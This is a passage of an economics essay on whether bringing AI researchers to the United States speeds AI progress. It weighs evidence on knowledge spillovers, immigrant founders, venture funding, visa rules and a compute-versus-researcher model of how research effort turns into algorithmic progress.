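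Evidence from Nazi Germany also suggests that proximity alone does little for established scientists. In 1933 the government began dismissing Jewish scholars from universities. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, and found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even outstanding ones, reduced their output. In an earlier version of the paper, Waldinger found that professors did depend on the quality of their co-authors, and that doctoral students depended heavily on the quality of the local faculty.

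Some of the dismissed chemists went to America. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared two groups of patent classes: 60 in which these émigrés had worked and 106 in which only other German chemists had. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31 per cent more in the émigrés' classes. But émigrés might have ended up in fields that were about to grow anyway, or prejudice might have kept them out of the best ones. To address this, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and got 71 per cent. The effect shrinks when they allow for existing trends in each class.

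The increase came from people who entered the émigrés' fields. Most of these newcomers had never before patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors in those fields did not become more productive. The émigrés, a few dozen professors, apparently opened up areas of chemistry that Americans then moved into.

Immigrant inventors may also help their collaborators more than US-born inventors do. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, estimate that immigrants make up 16 per cent of American inventors and produce 23 per cent of patents. They also found that when an inventor died before the age of 60, collaborators' productivity fell more if the inventor was an immigrant. Using a simple model based on these results, they attribute 32 per cent of American innovation to immigrants, more than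 half of it through the help they give to US-born collaborators.

The 32 per cent does not subtract what these inventors would have done elsewhere. Nor does it measure what one more arrival would add.

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) gives the largest estimate of what one arrival adds, finding that one extra top inventor raised patenting by local inventors by 6 per cent. The paper used differences in state income tax to predict where America's most prolific inventors would move between 1977 and 2009. This helps to separate the effect of an arrival from the tendency of inventors to move to places that are already doing well. Patenting rose by 4 per cent among locals who had never invented anything with the newcomer and did not share an employer with them, which suggests that knowledge spreads beyond the people a newcomer works with directly.

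An effect of 6 per cent per arrival cannot hold everywhere. One area gained 81 top inventors in one year, and compounding 6 per cent that many times would multiply its patents more than a hundredfold. The estimate may be about right for places that rarely gain a top inventor, but we can learn little from it about San Francisco.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate established professors from people who are still learning a field. Established professors already know their subject and can consult people elsewhere, so a brilliant colleague in the same department adds little. Doctoral students and people entering a new field have much more to learn, which would explain why German students suffered when faculty left and why new entrants accounted for the growth in American chemistry.

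A newcomer's effect also depends on what they know. The émigré chemists brought expertise that was scarce in America, whereas a specialist in a technique that many researchers already use has less to teach. Newcomers can also compete with established researchers for jobs and journal space, which lowers some estimates of the effect.

Studies of deaths and dismissals may also understate how much an arriving researcher adds. When a scientist dies, colleagues keep what they have already learned from her and lose only what she would have taught them later. Azoulay and colleagues similarly say that a full account would need to include how the star scientist benefited the field while alive.

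Academics publish their results, so someone in another city can read them. People in companies often can't read about each other's work until a patent appears, and companies employed more than nine-tenths of the inventors in Moretti's data. This may be why proximity seems to matter more among inventors in the patent studies than among professors, though the problems with Moretti's tests make it hard to be sure.

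### What the home country loses

Spillovers lost at home offset part of the American gain. If the elasticity is the same in both countries, the net gain is:

> Net spillover = elasticity × (output per researcher in the US − output per researcher at home)

Suppose the elasticity is 0.07 and each researcher produces 1.5 units of output in the United States and 1 at home. When one researcher moves to the United States, the output of American colleagues rises by a total of 0.105 units and that of colleagues at home falls by 0.07. The net gain across both groups is 0.035 units, a third of the American gain.

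The net gain is larger if the elasticity rises with the size of the cluster, as Wiebe's estimates suggest. When someone leaves a small cluster with an elasticity of 0.02 for a large one with an elasticity of 0.14, former colleagues lose 0.02 units and new ones gain 0.21. But if someone leaves another large hub, such as Beijing, colleagues there might lose 0.14, and the net gain would fall to 0.07.

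The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much scattering talent would slow innovation, as Ng claims it does. Splitting one hub in half would cut total output by about 5 per cent if the elasticity is 0.07, and by about 13 per cent if it is 0.2. Moretti's even spread scatters researchers far more than immigration policy is likely to, since it puts as many computer scientists in Memphis as in San Francisco.

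Some losses to the home country take years to appear. Moser and colleagues summarise Waldinger's other research on German universities, which found that departments with dismissals had large and persistent declines in output. The declines came from hiring weaker people afterwards and from doctoral students doing worse, not from the scientists who remained. A count of what colleagues produce in the year after a departure would miss most of this. Germany is an extreme case, because the government that dismissed the scientists went on to damage the universities in other ways, whereas a university that loses one AI professor to Stanford can usually try to hire a replacement.

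Emigrants also remain useful to the people they leave. Bernstein and colleagues found that immigrant inventors rely more than other inventors on foreign technologies and collaborators, and that they help knowledge cross borders. If a researcher in California still works with a former student in Bangalore, the home country keeps part of the spillover that the sum counts as lost.

### Open papers and secret methods in AI

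AI researchers can learn a great deal without meeting anyone. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model and a description of how it had trained the model to reason, and people anywhere could build on both. Shared code and video calls also make it easier to work together at a distance. The results from academic science probably carry over fairly well to AI researchers who publish openly, and their moving to San Francisco would do little for colleagues who could already read their papers and write to them.

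Easier communication has not always dispersed people, however. Between 1971 and 2007, the share of American computing inventors in the ten largest clusters kept rising, to about 70 per cent, despite the arrival of email and the web. This is weaker evidence than a measured loss from working apart, because it shows only where employers and inventors wanted to be, and it predates widespread remote work.

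The leading AI companies are also much more secretive than universities. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who join companies publish less. As a result, mostly the newcomer's own company learns from them, and the rest of the city has to wait for someone to change jobs. This makes California's ban on non-compete clauses more important. Secrecy also leads rival laboratories to repeat each other's failed experiments, so a single recruit who knows what not to try can save a team months.

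If companies keep their know-how to themselves, which company a researcher joins may matter more than which country they work in. Someone who joins Google DeepMind in London can learn from colleagues there, and teach them, without an American visa. The visa matters more when a company keeps its most sensitive work at an American headquarters, or when the researcher would otherwise join a company with much less know-how.

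None of the studies measures spillovers inside a leading AI laboratory, but a simple example shows how large they could be. If a newcomer to a team of 200 brings a method that saves each colleague 1 per cent of their time, the team gains two researcher-years every year, far more than the 0.07 for an average arrival. If the team would have found the method six months later anyway, the total gain is one researcher-year.

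## How American funding turns researchers into AI companies

A researcher who knows how to train a large model can take that knowledge to a new company instead of an existing rival. The third step of the argument is that this happens more readily in the United States, so attracting researchers there also creates AI companies that would not otherwise exist. The claim is mostly about funding, because an AI company may have to pay for an enormous amount of computing before it has anything to sell.

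### From researcher to founder

The first money usually comes from venture capital firms, which buy shares in many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to make up for the losses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists a first round of $2 billion in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which the Albanian-born engineer Mira Murati started with other former OpenAI researchers. Rounds that large are rare even in California. A researcher who needs a few million dollars can also find it in London, Paris or Toronto, often with government help. Britain gives tax relief to people who invest in start-ups, and France has a state investment bank, Bpifrance. In China, the first backer may be a local government fund or an existing business. For example, the hedge fund High-Flyer founded and funded DeepSeek.

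The difference grows when a company needs billions to train larger models. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round and Anthropic raised $13 billion in another. Mistral, the leading French AI company, raised €1.7 billion that September, and Cohere, the leading Canadian one, raised $500 million in August. Chinese start-ups raise money from technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and from the state, which announced a $138 billion venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March 2025.

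Much of this money goes straight to companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, a cloud provider, is worth $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027. Some cloud providers buy shares in their customers, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Amazon did with Anthropic, and then get part of the money back as payment for computing power. Founders in Britain, France or Canada can make similar deals with the same American providers. Chinese founders have a harder time because American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

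Early customers help startups raise their next round, and in San Francisco those customers may be other AI companies. Mercor, for example, supplies AI labs with experts who help train models, and was valued at $10 billion in October 2025. The federal government has been a much smaller source of money. Stanford HAI estimates that federal AI contracts and grants totaled $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. French and Canadian founders have smaller home markets, though some customers prefer a supplier outside the United States. The French shipping group CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million over five years on Mistral's technology. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, which leaves a very large market to local companies.

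A growing company also has to hire people who have already done similar work elsewhere. California's ban on non-compete clauses helps, but other places also restrict them. Ontario, where Cohere has its headquarters, banned most of them in 2021, and French and Chinese employers generally have to pay departing workers to enforce one. The Bay Area's bigger advantage is probably the number of people there worth hiring. Start-ups can also lose staff to other companies. In July 2025 Google hired key people from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

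Early investors eventually want to sell their shares, either to a company that buys the whole start-up or to the public on a stock exchange. OpenAI bought the hardware start-up IO for $6.5 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave, which runs AI data centres, raised $1.5 billion by listing its shares. Founders in other countries can use the same buyers and exchanges. ServiceNow, a Californian software company, bought Element AI of Montreal in 2020. Founders can also list outside the United States, as two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, did in Hong Kong in January 2026.

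### Where the money goes

The table gives Stanford HAI's figures for 2025. "Private investment" here means venture capital and similar funding for AI companies, counted in the country where each company is based.

| Country | Private AI investment | Share of world total | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 83% | 1,953 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 3.6% | 161 |
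| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 1.7% | 172 |
| France | $4.4 billion | 1.3% | 84 |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 1.2% | 79 |

Per person, the United States had a little over twice as many newly funded AI companies as Britain, but about ten times as much investment. Moving to California therefore raises a British researcher's chance of getting a company started by less than it raises the amount the company can later raise if it succeeds.

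Very few companies raise such amounts. Only 28 of the world's 5,505 AI investments in 2025 exceeded $1 billion, and four-fifths were below $50 million. Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion. That round and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines add up to $57.3 billion, a fifth of the American total. Companies in California received $218 billion, about three-quarters of all American investment.

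The table exaggerates the American lead over China because it leaves out the Chinese government's investment funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment it records for China since 2013. The figures also cover only funding rounds, so they omit what large companies spend on their own laboratories, such as Google's spending on DeepMind in London and High-Flyer's spending on DeepSeek in China.

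### The count behind "two-thirds"

*Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* (Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot, 2020) examined the founders of the 50 American companies on a 2019 Forbes list of AI start-ups. Thirty-three of the companies, or 66 per cent, had at least one immigrant founder. Advocates of skilled immigration often cite this figure as showing that immigrants founded two-thirds of America's top AI start-ups, but only 53 of the 125 founders, or 42 per cent, were immigrants.

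Huang and colleagues counted founders as immigrants if they were born, attended high school or began a first degree abroad, and later worked or studied in the United States, even if they did not stay. They counted thirteen founders with no public record of their early lives as native-born, so the true immigrant share may be higher.

The share of companies with an immigrant founder is higher than the share of founders who are immigrants, because most companies have several founders and a company counts if any one of them is an immigrant. If a quarter of all founders were immigrants and every company had three founders picked at random, 58 per cent of companies would have at least one immigrant founder. Later counts from the same Forbes list are similar. The National Foundation for American Policy's *New Research* (2023) found that 28 of 43 companies (65 per cent) had an immigrant founder,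 and the Institute for Progress's *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) found that 25 of 42 (60 per cent) did.

A much larger sample gives a lower figure. NBER's *Mixed Immigrant-Native Founding Teams Excel* (2026) summarises a study of 90,834 American start-ups, in which 36 per cent of the AI companies had an immigrant founder. The study identified immigrants by the first country on their LinkedIn profiles, so it misses many who arrived as children or whose profiles begin with an American university. This probably explains some of the gap. Immigrants may also be more common at the most promising companies, or those companies may have more founders.

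Immigrants start companies unusually often. *Immigration and Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2021) used tax and census records for 1.02 million firms that began between 2005 and 2010 and survived for five years. It counted the three best-paid people in a firm's first year as its founders. By that definition, 0.83 per cent of immigrants in the workforce started a firm, compared with 0.46 per cent of people born in America, a rate 80 per cent higher. Immigrants started more firms of every size, and firms with an immigrant founder were 35 per cent more likely to have a patent.

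These records cover restaurants as well as software companies. Defining founders by pay can also include a well-paid early employee and miss a founder who takes no salary. But Azoulay and colleagues found the same 80 per cent gap in a separate survey that asked owners whether they had founded the business.

### Whether the companies would have existed anyway

Azoulay and colleagues think immigrants may start more firms than native-born Americans because people willing to take risks are more likely to migrate, and because many visas select for ability. If so, many of them would probably have started companies at home too, but comparing the two groups doesn't show how many.

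In *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies*, Anderson (2026) counts 775 private American start-ups worth at least $1 billion, of which 455, or 59 per cent, have an immigrant founder. Anderson makes the strongest counterfactual claim, that few of these 455 companies would exist, or would have started in America, if their immigrant founders had not come. But a company that starts in Toronto instead of San Francisco could still do most of the same research.

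Some of the companies would probably have started in the United States anyway. Of the 455 companies, 45 per cent had at least one founder who was born in America and might have gone ahead with a different partner. Anthropic is on the list because of one British-born founder, Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who had worked on policy at OpenAI. Several of his co-founders had led research there and could presumably have started a laboratory without him. The list also includes people who arrived as children, and efforts to attract AI researchers have no effect on such cases. Munjal Shah of Hippocratic AI, for example, moved from India at the age of seven.

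Founders also respond to what other countries offer. *The Effect of Immigration Policy on Founding Location Choice* (Lee and Glennon, 2023) studied a Canadian programme that has offered permanent residence to start-up founders since 2013. According to *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa* (Burke, 2024), the programme made immigrants living in the United States 69 per cent more likely to start a company in Canada. The number who did so before was presumably small, but the increase shows that some people who can't easily found a company in America will do it elsewhere. Others go home, like the founder of Moonshot AI, who started it in Beijing after a doctorate in Pittsburgh.

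But some companies probably depend on partners whom the founder met in America. In the study that NBER summarises, start-ups with both immigrant and native-born founders were 20 per cent larger after three years than those with only native-born founders. They also had 117 per cent more patents than start-ups with only immigrant founders. Good founders tend to find good partners, so the mix of founders may not cause all of these differences. Still, an immigrant who had stayed at home would have had to find a different partner as well as different investors.

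### What the visa lottery shows about start-ups

The H-1B lottery is a better test of cause and effect, at least for employees. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2021) studied start-ups that applied for visas during four years when a lottery allocated every visa under the cap. The firms applied for only 2.5 visas each on average, so some won most of theirs and others won none.

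Firms with a win rate one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between firms, were 4.4 percentage points more likely to raise outside money within three years, on a base of about 44 per cent. They were also 1.4 points more likely to be sold or go public, on a base of about 10 per cent, and received 5.8 per cent more patents. The effect on funding came mainly from firms that offered foreign workers more than the going wage, which suggests that investors valued the workers' skills and not just cheap labour.

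An earlier study by Doran, Gelber and Isen found instead that H-1B workers displaced other employees and did little for patenting. Dimmock and colleagues point out that the earlier study relied on years when the lottery covered only a small fraction of the visas, about 150 in one year. The applications in those lotteries had arrived on the last possible day, so they may have been for less important workers. The earlier study also mixed start-ups with other firms. The newer result is probably the better guide for AI start-ups.

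Even so, this evidence shows what an employee adds to an existing company, which may differ from what a founder adds. It also compares winners with losers, so if a winner's investors would otherwise have backed another AI company, the visa has moved money within the industry without adding any. And as Dimmock and colleagues note, applying is so costly and uncertain that firms probably do it only for people they badly need, so an easier system might add less per worker.

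### Visas that discourage founding

Researchers admitted to the United States do not automatically have the right to start a company there, and the country has no visa specifically for founders. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, explains that H-1B holders must be employees without sole power over decisions. A rule that took effect in January 2025 made it easier for founders to get an H-1B through a company they control, at first for 18 months at a time. The O-1 is more flexible, but Neufeld notes that many founders qualify only after their start-up has succeeded, and they need the visa to start it.

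One founder in Huang and colleagues' sample started his first business while he was allowed to work in the United States after finishing his American degree. He failed to get an H-1B visa and had to move to Canada. Several years later he returned and started the company that made the Forbes list. That company still has a large office in Canada for workers who can't get American visas.

Joining someone else's start-up is risky too, because a worker waiting for a green card usually depends on the employer's sponsorship. Physics World's *Visa policies may restrict access to talent for US tech start-ups* reports a survey of 2,324 people with American doctorates who went into industrial research. About 16 per cent of the Americans joined start-ups, compared with 7 per cent of the foreigners, although the foreigners were just as likely to apply to start-ups and get offers.

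Diethorn (2023), in *Green Card Quotas and the Misallocation of Talent*, tested whether waiting times for green cards cause this difference. In October 2005, Chinese and Indian scientists with doctorates suddenly faced delays of several years, while people from most other countries did not. The delays reduced the affected group's chance of working at a start-up in the first ten years of their careers by 7.2 percentage points, or 42 per cent. This drop came from Chinese scientists; Indians faced longer waits but showed no drop, possibly because more of them sought a faster category of green card or residence in Canada. The effect may be smaller now, because a 2017 rule change lets workers whose employer closes keep their place in the queue if they find a new sponsor within 60 days.

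Visa rules that delay immigrants from starting companies may make some of those companies better. *Entrepreneur Experience and Success* (2024) used changes in green card queues to compare first-time immigrant founders with more and less work experience. Each extra year of experience raised the chance that their start-up would go public within a decade by 0.6 percentage points.

These obstacles are probably less serious for the most accomplished AI researchers. The O-1 criteria include prizes and published articles, which Huang and colleagues say are harder for founders to show than for people in more established lines of work. A researcher with well-known papers already has some of this evidence. Most others who enter on a temporary visa are more likely to work for Google or Amazon than to start a company. That could make them less inventive. Diethorn cites Akcigit and Goldschlag, who found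 that inventors hired by established firms produced 6 to 11 per cent less innovation than similar inventors hired by young ones. But in AI the established companies also have the most computing power, so keeping newcomers there could still speed up progress at the frontier.

### DeepMind and Mistral

American investors can also fund researchers who never move. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and its early backers included Elon Musk and Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's San Francisco investment firm. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and kept it in London. Google then paid for the research behind AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If Hassabis had moved to California, anyone relying on a simple count would attribute his American funding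 to the move, even though he could have raised it in London.

Mistral is a more recent case. Arthur Mensch had worked for Google's DeepMind in Paris, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix for Meta there, before they founded the company in 2023. They had therefore learned from American companies without leaving France. Within weeks, the Californian venture firm Lightspeed led their first funding round, which raised €105 million. Andreessen Horowitz, also a Californian venture firm, led the next. Microsoft invested in 2024 and began selling Mistral's models through its cloud service. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing chips, contributed the most to the €1.7 billion round in 2025.

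Mistral is still far smaller than its American rivals. Stanford HAI estimates its annualised revenue at $400 million, compared with $19 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. Being in France may explain some of that gap, but Mistral also started two years after Anthropic and more than seven after OpenAI. DeepMind avoided the problem of raising money in Europe by selling itself to Google. Mistral and DeepMind are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the European researchers whom American investors turned down or told to move to the United States first.

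Researchers in China have fewer ways to get American money without moving. Since January 2025, American rules have barred or restricted investment in many Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. Moving to the United States therefore improves a Chinese founder's access to American investors more than a French founder's, although the Chinese founder also gives up better funding at home.

### Whether another company speeds up the frontier

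A new laboratory can bring in money that existing ones would not have received, because investors who missed the chance to buy into OpenAI may want a stake in its next rival. Private AI investment more than doubled in 2025, so companies were clearly not competing for a fixed sum. But the money speeds up research only if it buys additional resources, and when chips are scarce, part of it just raises their price.

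New companies also put pressure on old ones. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not offered it to the general public. It announced a public version, Bard, within about ten weeks. Competition clearly brought that release forward. Its effect on the underlying research is harder to see, though Google later reorganised its AI work and spent much more on it.

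That reorganisation also shows the drawback of splitting researchers between laboratories. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining the two teams and backing them with Google's computing power would significantly speed up progress. Executives usually say such things about mergers, but Google did choose to combine two strong laboratories when it could have kept them separate.

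Suppose three laboratories have 100,000 chips each, and a fourth enters while the total stays the same. If they share the chips equally, each has 75,000, and the largest training run any of them can complete in a given time uses a quarter less computing. But four laboratories, rather than three, are independently looking for better methods. The newcomer slows the frontier if progress depends mainly on the size of the largest training run, and may speed it up if progress depends more on trying different ideas. If the newcomer's investors pay for 100,000 additional chips, the others lose only the staff it hires from them.

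Many AI start-ups do no frontier research. Gamma, for instance, raised $68 million in 2025 for a product that makes presentations. A researcher who leaves a leading laboratory for a company like that reduces the effort going into frontier research. But such companies often pay to use the most capable models, and some of that revenue goes towards training the next ones.

Comparing countries gives another reason to doubt that AI progress speeds up in proportion to funding. American companies received 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, yet Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. This is weak evidence about how fast the frontier advances, because Chinese developers can learn from American models once they appear, and the private investment figures leave out much of China's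 spending. But it suggests that start-up funding is a poor measure of what a country's researchers achieve.

How much a new company adds to the sum depends on how many of its researchers would otherwise have done similar work. Suppose one newcomer in fifty starts a company that would not have existed elsewhere, and it employs 20 researchers who each produce 1.5 units a year. If 15 of them would have done equally useful AI research for someone else, the company adds the work of the other five, which is 7.5 units a year, or 0.15 for each of the fifty newcomers. If all 20 would have done equally useful work at existing laboratories, the company adds nothing unless it also brings extra computing power or better ideas, or pushes its rivals to work faster.

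## How much extra researchers advance the frontier

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, whether they work at a new company or an old one. If chips are scarce, twice as many researchers will not make AI improve twice as fast. The fifth step of the argument, that extra work pushes the frontier forward, therefore depends on what additional people can achieve with existing chips and on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

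### People and compute

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model usually tries it on a small model, then on larger ones if it works. When twenty colleagues want the same chips, some of them have to wait or run smaller tests. They can partly make up for this by thinking harder about which experiments are worth running. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula:

> R = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

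- R is research effort, the amount of useful research that gets done in a year.
- C is the compute available for research, and L (for labour) is the work of researchers. Both start at 1, so L = 2 means twice as much work as now.
- a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − a as the weight on researchers.
- r sets how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, this elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers.

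If the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are poor substitutes, and a shortage of either limits output. If it is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes R = C^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose a is 0.7 and researchers' work grows by 10 per cent while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 1, effort rises by about 2.9 per cent (1.1^0.3 ≈ 1.029). At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and effort rises by about 2.8 per cent (1/(0.7 + 0.3/1.1) ≈ 1.028). The table gives the increase in effort for larger changes and other elasticities.

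| Elasticity of substitution | 10% more researchers | Twice as many | Ten times as many | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 23% | 100% | No limit |
| 2.58 | 3.0% | 27% | 192% | No limit |

Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2.58 makes almost no difference for a few recruits, but it matters a lot for a mass shift of researchers. At 0.5, adding researchers without adding chips can never raise effort by more than 43 per cent.

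Losing researchers reduces effort more when the elasticity is lower. Halving their number cuts effort by 19 per cent at an elasticity of 1, 23 per cent at 0.5 and 43 per cent at 0.1. So if people and compute are poor substitutes, a country gains little from doubling its researchers but would lose a great deal if half of them left.

When the change is small, the weights matter more than the elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to infer the weights from spending. If a company minimises its costs, the share of its research budget that goes to researchers equals the percentage rise in effort from 1 per cent more researchers. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, close to the 0.3 in the example. In ordinary research and development, labour accounts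 for around 70 per cent of spending, according to figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). With that weight, 10 per cent more researchers would add about 7 per cent to effort, rather than about 3 per cent. This difference is a good reason not to apply results from other sciences directly to AI.

Another rough check comes from a disagreement over how much faster AI assistants would have to make Anthropic's staff to double its overall progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, interprets that as researchers working about 40 times as fast. Redwood's own guess is about five times as fast. At an elasticity of 1, Anthropic's figure implies a weight on researchers of 0.19 and Redwood's implies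 0.43. Both weights may overstate what recruits would add, because hiring more people requires more coordination than making each person faster.

### How easily researchers can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at AI laboratories. It uses changes in the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

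Measuring compute by the amount of calculation it could do gave an elasticity of 2.58. The price of calculation fell steeply and companies bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if compute can easily replace people.

Their other specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments need more compute as models grow, so they became more expensive relative to wages even though compute got cheaper. Companies kept running them anyway, which gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

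The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. The two sources may define experiments differently. The results would be biased if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year.

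Whitfill and Wu say that their results were qualitatively similar in every check they tried. But in one check, which calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That crosses 1, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell the two apart.

Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing as a stand-in, but a factory's machines and workers may combine quite differently from chips and researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out researchers and treats compute for experiments as the only input, mainly because this is plausible and simplifies the calculation.

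One fairly good argument supports an elasticity below 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Researchers can often confirm ordinary improvements by testing them on small models, but they can't confirm these innovations that way, however clever they are.

Experiments inside companies could give a better answer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomised amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, and with twice the compute and the same researchers. Until somebody does this, 0.5 to 1 seems a reasonable guess. Within that range, 10 per cent more researchers would add about 3 per cent to effort.

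### How effort becomes progress

More effort leads to better methods, but the improvement may shrink over time. Whitfill and Wu use a standard equation for this:

> Yearly gain in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI methods, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the compute. R is research effort, as before, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, meaning that constant effort produces ever smaller percentage gains.

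For example, suppose φ is 0 and λ is 1. If A is 100 and a year's effort adds 50, methods improve by 50 per cent. Once A reaches 200, the same effort still adds 50, but that is only a 25 per cent improvement. To keep improving methods by 50 per cent a year, developers have to keep increasing their effort.

If ideas get harder to find, a permanent increase in effort speeds up progress only for a while. In the long run, developers reach each level of efficiency somewhat earlier than they otherwise would have. If effort was already growing steadily, this lead equals the time it would have taken to grow by the same amount without the increase.

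Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI laboratories grew two- or threefold a year and that the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. In their calculations, they assume that both triple each year. At that rate, a 3 per cent increase in research effort is worth about ten days of growth. The table uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight on researchers of 0.3.

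| Permanent increase in researchers' work | Increase in effort | Time gained if effort triples each year | Time gained if effort grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1 day | 6 days |
| 10% | 2.9% | 10 days | 8 weeks |
| 100% | 23% | 10 weeks | 14 months |

The thousand researchers in the opening example, who added 1 per cent to the world's research work by moving, would therefore bring better methods forward by about a day. The effect could be larger if only the leading companies' research advances the frontier. If those companies employ 10,000 researchers and the thousand newcomers all join them, their research staff grows by 10 per cent and better methods arrive about ten days sooner, provided the companies would not have hired a thousand other people instead.

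These gains are in methods alone. Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, and training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year. With that growth included, the models would be about four days ahead instead of ten. At first, 1 per cent more research work raises the frontier's rate of advance by about 0.13 per cent. This is close to the opening section's figure of 0.1 for a world in which compute is the main bottleneck.

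Even this may overstate researchers' contribution. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that just two innovations account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could trace between 2017 and 2023. These were the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute in larger models, so measured efficiency kept rising as companies trained larger models, even without new inventions. The paper extrapolates from smaller experiments and covers only the first stage of training, so it may miss much of what researchers have contributed since.

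However, the gain in time depends on how fast effort grows. If shortages of chips, electricity or money slow that growth from its recent pace to 20 per cent a year, the same recruits will bring progress forward by weeks instead of days.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

The formula leaves out displacement, the work that others would have done in the newcomers' jobs. The blog post cited in the opening section observed that American science did not noticeably accelerate when Soviet scientists arrived. The best evidence on displacement comes from mathematics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States.

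*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, used the sudden arrival of Soviet mathematicians as a natural experiment. According to Harvard's *After the Cold War*, Soviet and Western mathematicians had previously collaborated little and had only infrequent exchanges. The newcomers therefore brought a great deal of work that Americans had not absorbed. Because they were concentrated in particular fields, Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not, before and after 1992.

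Americans in the overlapping fields became less productive, though they should have gained most if learning from brilliant colleagues were the main effect. They became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper. NBER's 2012 summary of the study describes the decline as typical of the Americans whose research overlapped most with the Soviets'.

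The American mathematicians who were already there produced fewer papers in total, and the Soviets' papers filled the gap. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrivals greatly increased the total amount of mathematics, though they could still have increased it moderately. Americans who left mathematics may also have done useful work elsewhere, which a count of mathematics papers would miss.

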